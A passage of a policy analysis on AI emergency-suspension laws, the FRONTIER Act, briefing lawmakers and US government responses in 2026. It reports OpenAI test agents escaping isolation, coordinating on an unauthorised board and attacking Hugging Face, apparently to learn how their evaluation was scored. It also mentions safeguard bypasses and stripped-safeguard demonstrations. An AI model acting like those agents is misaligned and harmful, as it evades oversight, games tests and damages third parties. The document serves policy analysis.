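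The word "imminent" may matter more than the figures, because a judge who reads it in the ordinary way will want evidence that the harm is close. In June, Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A model could meet that description months before anyone used it in an attack.

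The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent" but seems to set a lower bar. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on this scale. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the harm to come later. A court might not accept that reading, so the sponsors would do well to settle the point in the text.

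Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The deadline doesn't limit how long the assessment takes or how long the department can take to act. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 72-hour rule for its verifiers, who must report at least every six months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 between reports six months apart. The bill partly addresses this by requiring an extra report within seven days if a verifier decides that its earlier approval no longer holds.

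Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department, after a warning, to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, so the burden of delay would fall on the government. The FRONTIER Act would shift that burden to the developer by letting the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the developer received it. The order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing, but courts could not review the order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

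Anthropic had a direct interest in this choice, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it explicitly binds the President. There is a good case for such a clause, since it stops an administration from using safety as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes. But if the permitted procedure is slow, the government has no faster option in an emergency.

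Critics also attacked the draft's rules for evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the trigger could fail even if the rest of the bill works well, because it depends on an evaluator reporting bad news about its own client. The FRONTIER Act would instead require verifiers to hold a licence, which they could lose if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. CNA reported that Bullock nevertheless called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done.

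By 20 October, Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite its draft bill's wording on which state laws the bill would override. A 5 November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still describes an early, private draft.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. From 11 to 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to a technical report it published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

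METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

The breach is a useful test of the rules because it was serious and uncontrolled, but the damage it did was far below all of the legal limits. The table assumes that each rule had been fully in force in July.

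| Trigger | Would it have applied? | Earliest or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | Very probably, as a loss of control | By 23 July |
| EU code of practice, incident report | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | By 25 July |
| SB 53, incident report | Probably not | By 4 August if it did |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Arguably | From 20 July |
| Anthropic's draft, court order | Unlikely | From 20 July at the earliest |
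| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, ban on release | No, if OpenAI had not released the model | None |

The dates count from 20 July because OpenAI could not report an incident that it didn't know it had caused. By then the attack had been over for a week, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, although it might have helped the next victim.

A few words make SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act treat loss of control differently. The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post, the Canary Institute interprets the act as requiring a federal report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the institute wants Congress to confirm that interpretation.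 Both texts also count cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That might cover the unauthorised message board, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An emergency order is harder to judge. Someone could argue that if hundreds of agents will attack a real company without instructions, the same behaviour aimed at a payment system could cost over $1 billion, which might be a material risk even though the actual damage was much smaller. OpenAI would reply that it had contained the agents, and the Secretary would have to lift any order once the risk was no longer imminent. The FRONTIER Act allows a limited order, so the Secretary could have let OpenAI continue its tests once an outside specialist had confirmed that the agents were isolated.

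Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that a disaster was close, even though the agents' developer said it had already contained them. The trigger would have been hardest to use when the agents were most dangerous, because before 20 July the department would not have known whom to take to court.

A capability threshold could have applied in February, five months before the breach, when OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity under its own policy. But a government rule that required safeguards only for customers' use would not have covered an attack that started inside the company. The "then" in the network example therefore covers internal testing as well as release.

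### How high to set the bar

A high bar for suspending a model protects developers and their customers from needless interruptions. As an invented example, suppose a model earns $50 million a day and is mistakenly suspended for 45 days. Its developer would lose $2.25 billion, and customers who depend on the model would lose more. If officials can suspend models on weak evidence, they will sometimes do so by mistake, and companies may start hiding test results that could be used against them.

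On the same figures, a suspension that would prevent a loss of $20 billion is worth its direct cost once the chance of that loss exceeds about 11 per cent. If customers lose as much as the developer does, the break-even chance is about 22 per cent. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean "more likely than not" would refuse the order until the chance passed 50 per cent, so the law would block worthwhile suspensions when the chance was between break-even and 50 per cent.

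Slow enforcement matters most when nobody can reverse the release. Suppose an evaluator finishes its assessment ten days before a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Reporting the result takes three days, officials take five more to prepare their case, and the judge takes another seven to decide. The order arrives five days after people have started downloading the model, and nobody can recall their copies. If the developer had kept the model on its own computers, the order would still have been useful, because the developer could have switched the model off. A legislature could therefore reasonably set a lower bar for delaying an open-weight release than for suspending a model that customers reach through the developer.

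It can also set a different threshold for each response. Reporting is a small burden, so it makes sense to require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model, even if no one is hurt. An outside investigation should require somewhat more evidence, and a suspension much more. The FRONTIER Act follows part of this pattern, but the Canary Institute points out that the Act gives officials no power to demand documents after an incident. Only the verifiers of roughly five companies would have to alert the Secretary to an imminent risk, and the Secretary would not have to act on the alert.

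Penalties need the same check. Violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, a fifth of what the model in the example earns daily. The bill's prison terms of up to ten years for deliberate violations would probably deter executives more than the fine.

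## Briefing lawmakers

A legislator who has to vote on emergency orders and daily fines may first hear about the risk in a 45-minute meeting. The fullest public account of such meetings comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. About four in ten of the people in her sample were MPs, a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, from May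 2025, describes the meetings in more detail.

### Before the meeting

The briefer usually asks for the meeting. García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and she then had more success writing to people she had never met. She sent reminders relentlessly, and nobody complained, while some people thanked her.

The same approach had worked in Washington. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while he worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. He got most of them by sending one short email to staff who handled technology policy.

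Lawmakers now ask for information themselves. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An invited briefer should find out what prompted the invitation and address that first.

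García Martínez offered a 45-minute session. Stanford's AI institute held a much longer one, a boot camp for Congress that ran for several days in August (Stanford HAI, 2026). Its opening speakers included Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who has a stake in how Congress treats AI. A long course leaves time for the basics, but most legislators will never attend one.

Briefers should assume that lawmakers know very little about AI. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using a chat assistant for simple tasks. One parliamentary staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

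In two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, 52 per cent also felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent felt adequately informed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which cover 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the surveys, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about policies than about what AI would do.

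Those answers are over three years old and come from local officials, who don't write national law. But García Martínez noticed something similar in Britain, where a parliamentarian's background, such as a computer science degree or a child working in technology, affected the meeting more than party did. A briefer can therefore describe the risk to everyone in the same words and expect the parties to disagree mostly about the remedy. This may change. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff studied whether AI policy, which at first looked bipartisan, is becoming a party issue, partly by surveying 129 American state legislators.

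### What to say first

García Martínez begins with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She hands the parliamentarian the list of signatories, explains who the main ones are, and then asks what could have worried them so much. If she opened by saying herself that AI could cause human extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to defend the claim on her own authority before explaining anything.

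A list of names gets a busy person's attention, but it shows only that prominent people are worried. A legislator who accepts a claim because of who made it may drop it when another expert disagrees. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House of Representatives roundtable in April 2026 at which Representative Eli Crane asked whether the race to build AI might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, although he wanted the government to fund safety research. Anyone who had relied only on the list of names would have had no way to judge between them.

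The explanation that follows has to be short enough for the legislator to repeat, because constituents and colleagues will ask about it. García Martínez avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" and explains what they refer to instead. To explain why developers can't fully predict their own systems, she says that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and its developers can't easily see how it reaches an answer. She explains this before she mentions that a model might deceive its developer.

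She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show are safe before the public uses them. The comparison is easy to follow, but she warns that the conversation can turn to bridges and not return to AI.

One sentence might be enough for the network example: "In a British government test, an AI system took over a realistic company network by itself, but nobody was defending the network." A legislator who remembers only that sentence will still know the test's main limitation.

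Objections often rest on beliefs that the listener hasn't stated. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company developed something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. She suggests asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm. Others argue that governments couldn't control social media and so can't control AI. She replies that this is a reason to act before a technology spreads. When people suspect company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, she points to scientists with no product to sell and to employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out. These examples address the suspicion about motive, but they don't show that the warnings are correct.

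### What to ask for, and what to do afterwards

Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions the next steps much earlier. A legislator who hears about an enormous danger but is given nothing to do about it will reasonably turn to a problem they can solve, such as a bad bus service.

ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a public statement. Signing takes a minute, and anyone can check who has signed. By contrast, many of the congressional staff Akash met asked whether he had draft legislation, which he didn't. He had helped write a paper over 20 pages long for a government consultation, and later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through his meetings, he started bringing a one-page summary. If he did it again, he would bring the summary from the start, along with a short draft bill.

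A briefer should also decide beforehand what they are willing to give up. García Martínez advises campaigners to protect the parts a policy depends on and not to lose the whole policy over a minor detail. In the network example, the briefer might insist on a test against live defenders before release but accept either a government body or a licensed company as the tester.

Both accounts warn that legislators and their staff are polite to everyone, so compliments reveal little about whether a meeting worked. Akash looked for people who later sent him questions, introduced him to colleagues or showed him their drafts. Only a minority did, but he thought most of the benefit came from them. García Martínez ends each meeting by asking whether a colleague might be interested. She also learned to accept an MP's offer of coffee, even if the queue is long, because someone who rushes through their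 points and leaves seems to be selling something.

Trust matters more to her than a polished performance. She advises briefers to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She also advises them never to change the message to suit a party, since parliamentarians talk to one another.

### The word "extinction"

When ControlAI showed its statement to several MPs and staff, all of them said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word because leading experts had used it to describe the risk. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement. García Martínez concludes that a campaign should change a message it considers essential only after a great deal of contrary feedback.

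The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign. It's unclear whether the word helped, because ControlAI didn't offer a version without it. A milder statement might have attracted 200 names, or it might have made so little impression that it attracted 50.

The statement was also easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. Its first sentence only reports that scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of that risk. In the rest, signatories say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. ControlAI has since begun arguing for a ban on superintelligence, but a signature on the statement should not count as support for that ban.

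### What 125 signatures show

A growing share of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have supported its campaign. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported it. By March 2026 the figure was about one in two, according to Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI. In the most detailed assessment, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put it at about 48.5 per cent. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, recruited by about three staff.

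The assessors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. The assessors disclose all this and invite criticism, but they conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, so their figures are worth checking.

The 48.5 per cent covers only politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, and it leaves out anyone who signed by email. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a briefing, but the assessment doesn't give the number of meetings behind the percentage. There were a little over 160 meetings. If the percentage covered all of them, they produced about 80 signatures, so roughly 45 of the 125 probably came in some other way.

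According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. If the share of MPs who agreed really rose from a third over the first 70 meetings to nearly half over all 140, almost two-thirds of the second 70 must have agreed. Better briefings may explain part of that rise, but part probably came from the names already on the list.

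ControlAI's briefings had no control group. The people who agreed to meet were presumably more interested than those who ignored the emails, and AI was in the news throughout. To isolate the effect of the briefing, ControlAI could randomly select half of the parliamentarians who agree to a meeting, brief them now and the rest in three months, and compare the two groups before the second is briefed. Political scientists have run similar trials. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly chose which state legislators received research on pending bills.

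The assessors instead compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. However, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited MPs faster. It signed up 87 in about 12 months, or about seven a month. ControlAI's Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the two Houses, so it recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or about three a month. But the People's Pledge had a famous early supporter in Boris Johnson and a cause that most voters already favoured, while few MPs had heard of superintelligence. ControlAI's rate also depends on the starting date. The assessors count from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking for support that September, which would lower the overall rate from about eight signatures a month to about six.

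Getting lawmakers' signatures is also far from getting a law passed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another campaign on the list, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's supporters have so far produced two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment on emergency shutdown powers. MPs had not considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

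Akash used a stricter measure of success, which gives a much lower rate. He counted about four staff members, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help with legislation, or 6 to 8 per cent of his meetings. In about a tenth of offices, the member of Congress was considering introducing or working on a bill. Many other staff found the danger believable and were glad somebody else was working on it. If he had asked them to sign a statement, some would probably have signed.

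### What experiments add

The largest experiment with legislators tested emails rather than meetings. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Compared with the description alone, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and a story by 34 per cent. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the description, about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the story.

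Ethical and economic descriptions of AI policy worked equally well. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a blog post by the same researchers, says this held regardless of party. The experiment supports including both a story and a number. But Schiff and Schiff ran it in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and engaging with an email commits a legislator to very little. The experiment also didn't compare either description with a warning of catastrophe.

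Evidence on that comparison comes from the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, with the most support from Trump voters and the oldest people.

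Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on these subjects, and they slightly overstate the result in their summary. They write that existential risk was the weakest theme in every group, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only how strong the messages are relative to one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can lower a whole theme's result, as happened with mental health. Most importantly, Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make a member of the public sign a petition or contact a representative, and a legislator on a security committee may react quite differently.

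Critics of extinction warnings also fear that the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, people rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe on a five-point scale, and the existential risk headlines raised those ratings by about a quarter of a point. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely throughout.

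One of the three experiments hinted that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. People who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that was borderline statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The next, larger experiment found no such effect. A briefer can cite this work against the claim that extinction warnings make people stop caring about deepfakes. The experiments did not test how committees divide their time, and time spent on one danger does reduce the time left for others.

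### Catastrophe, national security or a measured ability

None of these studies compared openings with legislators, so the choice is partly a matter of judgment. ControlAI's record shows that briefers can open with catastrophe, and doing so tells the listener how much is at stake. A briefer who expects human extinction should not hide it, and Akash wished he had said more about loss of control. But the claim that AI could cause catastrophe takes a long time to explain, and no test can settle it within a parliamentary term.

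National security is familiar to legislators and already has committees, agencies and budgets. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) lists geopolitics, economics and ethics as the three most prominent ways of presenting AI policy in the United States. The British record can't show whether arguments about national security work better than arguments about extinction, because ControlAI's statement contains both. Raising national security may also lead legislators to support something other than what the briefer intended. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. A legislator could take that as a reason to test models more carefully or to build them faster.

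A measured ability is easier to check. Many lawmakers at the same roundtable were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking skills the company had recently announced. Six days later, the Department of Homeland Security and a House committee held a closed briefing where researchers demonstrated models with their safeguards removed, according to Aesop Academy (2026), an educational website. The models readily produced instructions for bombs, mass-casualty attacks and computer intrusions.

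A live demonstration like that is memorable, but the instructions may not work, and the audience doesn't learn how much the model adds to what people could find elsewhere. A test in which the model tries to take over the network itself, instead of explaining how to do it, avoids much of this problem because it shows whether the attack works.

For the network example, it makes sense to start with the measured ability, explain why it matters to national security, and present worse possibilities as forecasts. Someone briefing lawmakers on extinction risk can't substitute the network result for evidence about extinction, because a model that can break into a company is far less capable than one that can end humanity.

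### A one-page brief

This example is for a British MP who is not a minister. The test figures come from AISI. The probability range is invented, as in the earlier example.

> On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardest test network in all 12 attempts, with no human help during the attacks. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI estimated in May that the length of hacking task AI can complete had doubled about every five months since late 2024. Its earlier estimate was eight months. During the network tests, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. As of 7 December, we think it likely (60 to 80 per cent) that the model could take over some real company networks, but AISI has not tested this. The strongest objection is that a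 good security team may stop these attacks. If so, better defences will do more good than limits on AI models, and limits could deprive defenders of a useful tool. We ask you to write to the Secretary of State by 15 January to ask whether AISI will test the newest models against a live security team by the end of April, and who has the legal power to delay a model's release if it beats that team. This briefing is due for review on 4 May 2027, or earlier if anyone releases a model of similar strength for the public to download.

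Any MP can send that letter without accepting the 60 to 80 per cent figure, and the test might prove the objection right. The review date falls about five months after the finding, when models may be able to handle tasks twice as long. A real brief should also name its author and funders. In the United States, the request might be for a question at a hearing or support for a particular bill.

### Common failures

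| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast given as a finding | A probability of disaster appears in a list of measured results | Name the forecaster and call it a judgment |
| An undated score | "AI can now do this", with no model, tester or date | Add all three or leave it out |
| A problem with no request | The legislator asks what to do, or just says thank you | Ask for one action by a set date |
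| A request to the wrong person | A backbencher hears that the country needs a regulator | Ask for something in that person's power |
| A demonstration with no comparison | People remember the bomb instructions but not whether they would work | Show what a person could do without the model |
| A different message for each party | Two colleagues compare notes and find that they disagree | Give everyone the same page |
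| Politeness counted as success | The notes record compliments but no introductions or questions | Count what people do afterwards |

These mistakes are easy to make even when preparing in good faith. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres shares the material he took to congressional offices, including a four-page handout and a card for his own use. The card, *Cheat Sheet*, lists a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" under "key stats to drop", next to poll results and numbers of signatories. It credits the estimate to Anthropic's chief executive, but a listener who hears it among poll results may think that somebody measured it. The card also describes García Martínez's British meetings as congressional ones, a mistake that a Washington office would quickly notice.

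Old handouts also cause problems. The Center for AI Policy's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024) advised policymakers to consider compute thresholds like the one in President Biden's executive order, and reported that 69 per cent of voters supported the order. The order was revoked a year later, so anyone who used an undated copy of the briefing today would be recommending that Congress build on a rule that is no longer in force.

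García Martínez tests new arguments on parliamentary staff, who ask more questions than the lawmakers they work for and say plainly what they haven't understood. The same method works for a one-page brief. A staff member reads it for two minutes, hands it back, and explains it to a colleague. If the staff member says that AI can now hack into any company, the paragraph on uncertainty needs rewriting.

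## Judging what has moved governments to act

A briefer can count the actions one legislator takes after a meeting, but it is harder to tell what moves a whole government to act. Frontier safety frameworks rest partly on the hope that officials will respond when a developer announces that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In February 2026, when it rewrote its own framework, Anthropic remarked that governments do not automatically act when models cross thresholds, and events during the rest of the year tested that claim.

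| Signal | Clearest response | Delay | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and company heads warn of extinction, May 2023 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 5 months | ChatGPT had appeared six months before the warning |
| Anthropic switches on its level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | No clear response | | |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview but withholds it, 7 April 2026 | Voluntary executive order, 2 June | 8 weeks | Officials may have started work earlier |
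| Amazon's chief executive warns that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, 11 June | Forced suspension, 12 June | 1 day | Suspected Chinese access; a feud with Anthropic |
| Hugging Face discloses a breach, 16 July | Senate inquiry and a bill on AI agents, 9 September | 8 weeks | A researcher's resignation in the same week |
| OpenAI declares Astra "Critical", 1 September | No clear response | | |
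| Jacob Coxon resigns and AI leaders call for a slower pace, September | Statements from dozens of lawmakers, then a voluntary accord on 29 September | Days for the statements, 17 days for the accord | The breach; an election in November |

### Warnings and safeguards before 2026

The 2023 statement was a forecast and did not announce a threshold, yet the Bletchley summit followed within months and led to the promises at Seoul. The statement was not the only cause, because ChatGPT had already made it necessary for every government to say something about AI.

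Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of safeguards was much closer to what frameworks were designed to produce, but no federal rule followed. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era export rule that same month that would have covered model weights. California enacted SB 53 four months later, but that law grew out of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

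### The order that Trump postponed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model too dangerous to release and set up a $100 million coalition to strengthen companies' defences. This was a more expensive way to signal danger than a label in a company report.

The signal reached the White House partly through the banks. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, and that this fear helped draw in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials drafted an executive order and invited company heads to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

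Trump called off the ceremony that day. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an adviser on AI, had all spoken to him in the preceding hours, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" in the race with China. The order would have restricted developers very little, because the government would have had access to new models for up to 90 days before launch only if developers agreed, and a clause ruled out compulsory licensing.

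Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, concluded on 29 May that the administration's hands-off attitude had outweighed the evidence about Mythos. Four days later Trump signed a similar order after all. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that it cut the period for vetting a model to a month. The order still disclaimed any licensing regime, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and the law firm King & Spalding noted that the White House denied conducting "oversight" of models. California Insider reported that Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed that Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat", but said the order did almost nothing.

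Mythos probably helped move the administration from no policy on testing to a voluntary one. But Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that officials had spent months negotiating the May order. Anthropic had announced Mythos only six weeks before the planned signing, so some of that work may have begun before the announcement.

### The suspension of June 2026

Ten days into the administration's voluntary policy, the government forced a company to withdraw a product. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block hacking. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, told the White House that users might be able to get around the safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that officials spent about 24 hours trying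 to persuade Anthropic to take the model down.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign staff. To comply, it switched them off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

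Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials gave reasons elsewhere. Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the weakness, and an unnamed source said that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

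Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and repair some code. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The dispute was therefore over a safeguard, not over whether the model had crossed a threshold. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), objected that the order was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous to release.

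The legal basis became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has regularly sent them to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

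This letter relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first fits badly because the order applied to foreigners from every country and Commerce did not explain what the military-intelligence use was.

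The Harvard Law Review essay describes another, more basic problem. Export law covers the release of technology, but someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough answers, but it has not treated the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release. Its position might have been stronger if it had kept the rule on model weights that it scrapped in May 2025.

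Lawfare found the order's likely legal framework at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. House members from both parties demanded a legal justification on 18 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), and the company Legion Legaltech sued five days later. Commerce had lifted the controls by 1 July. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that Commerce had still not told Anthropic why it imposed them.

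Critics suspected another motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models (The Indian Express, *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Sacks denied any connection.

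The government's later treatment of OpenAI gives Thierer's suspicion some support. It issued no comparable order when OpenAI released Astra in September, days after OpenAI had declared it "Critical". But the two cases differed in other ways. OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest hacking skills, nobody is known to have brought the White House a warning like Jassy's, and by then Commerce knew that a second order would face legal trouble.

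### A breach, a designation and a resignation

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents only three days before. The FRONTIER Act is too long to have been written in three days, so the breach may have helped the bills get noticed but is very unlikely to have prompted them.

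The link is clearer for the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced on 9 September. They cited the breach as their example. Their bill would have a federal standards agency work out how to find and control AI agents. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the attack.

By then OpenAI had declared Astra "Critical". Two long news accounts of that week in Congress quote or describe more than a dozen lawmakers, and none of them mentions the designation. Both accounts are mainly about something else, so a few lawmakers may have noticed it. The lawmakers did mention Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just left the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Evan Hubinger, a scientist still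 at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance above 10 per cent.

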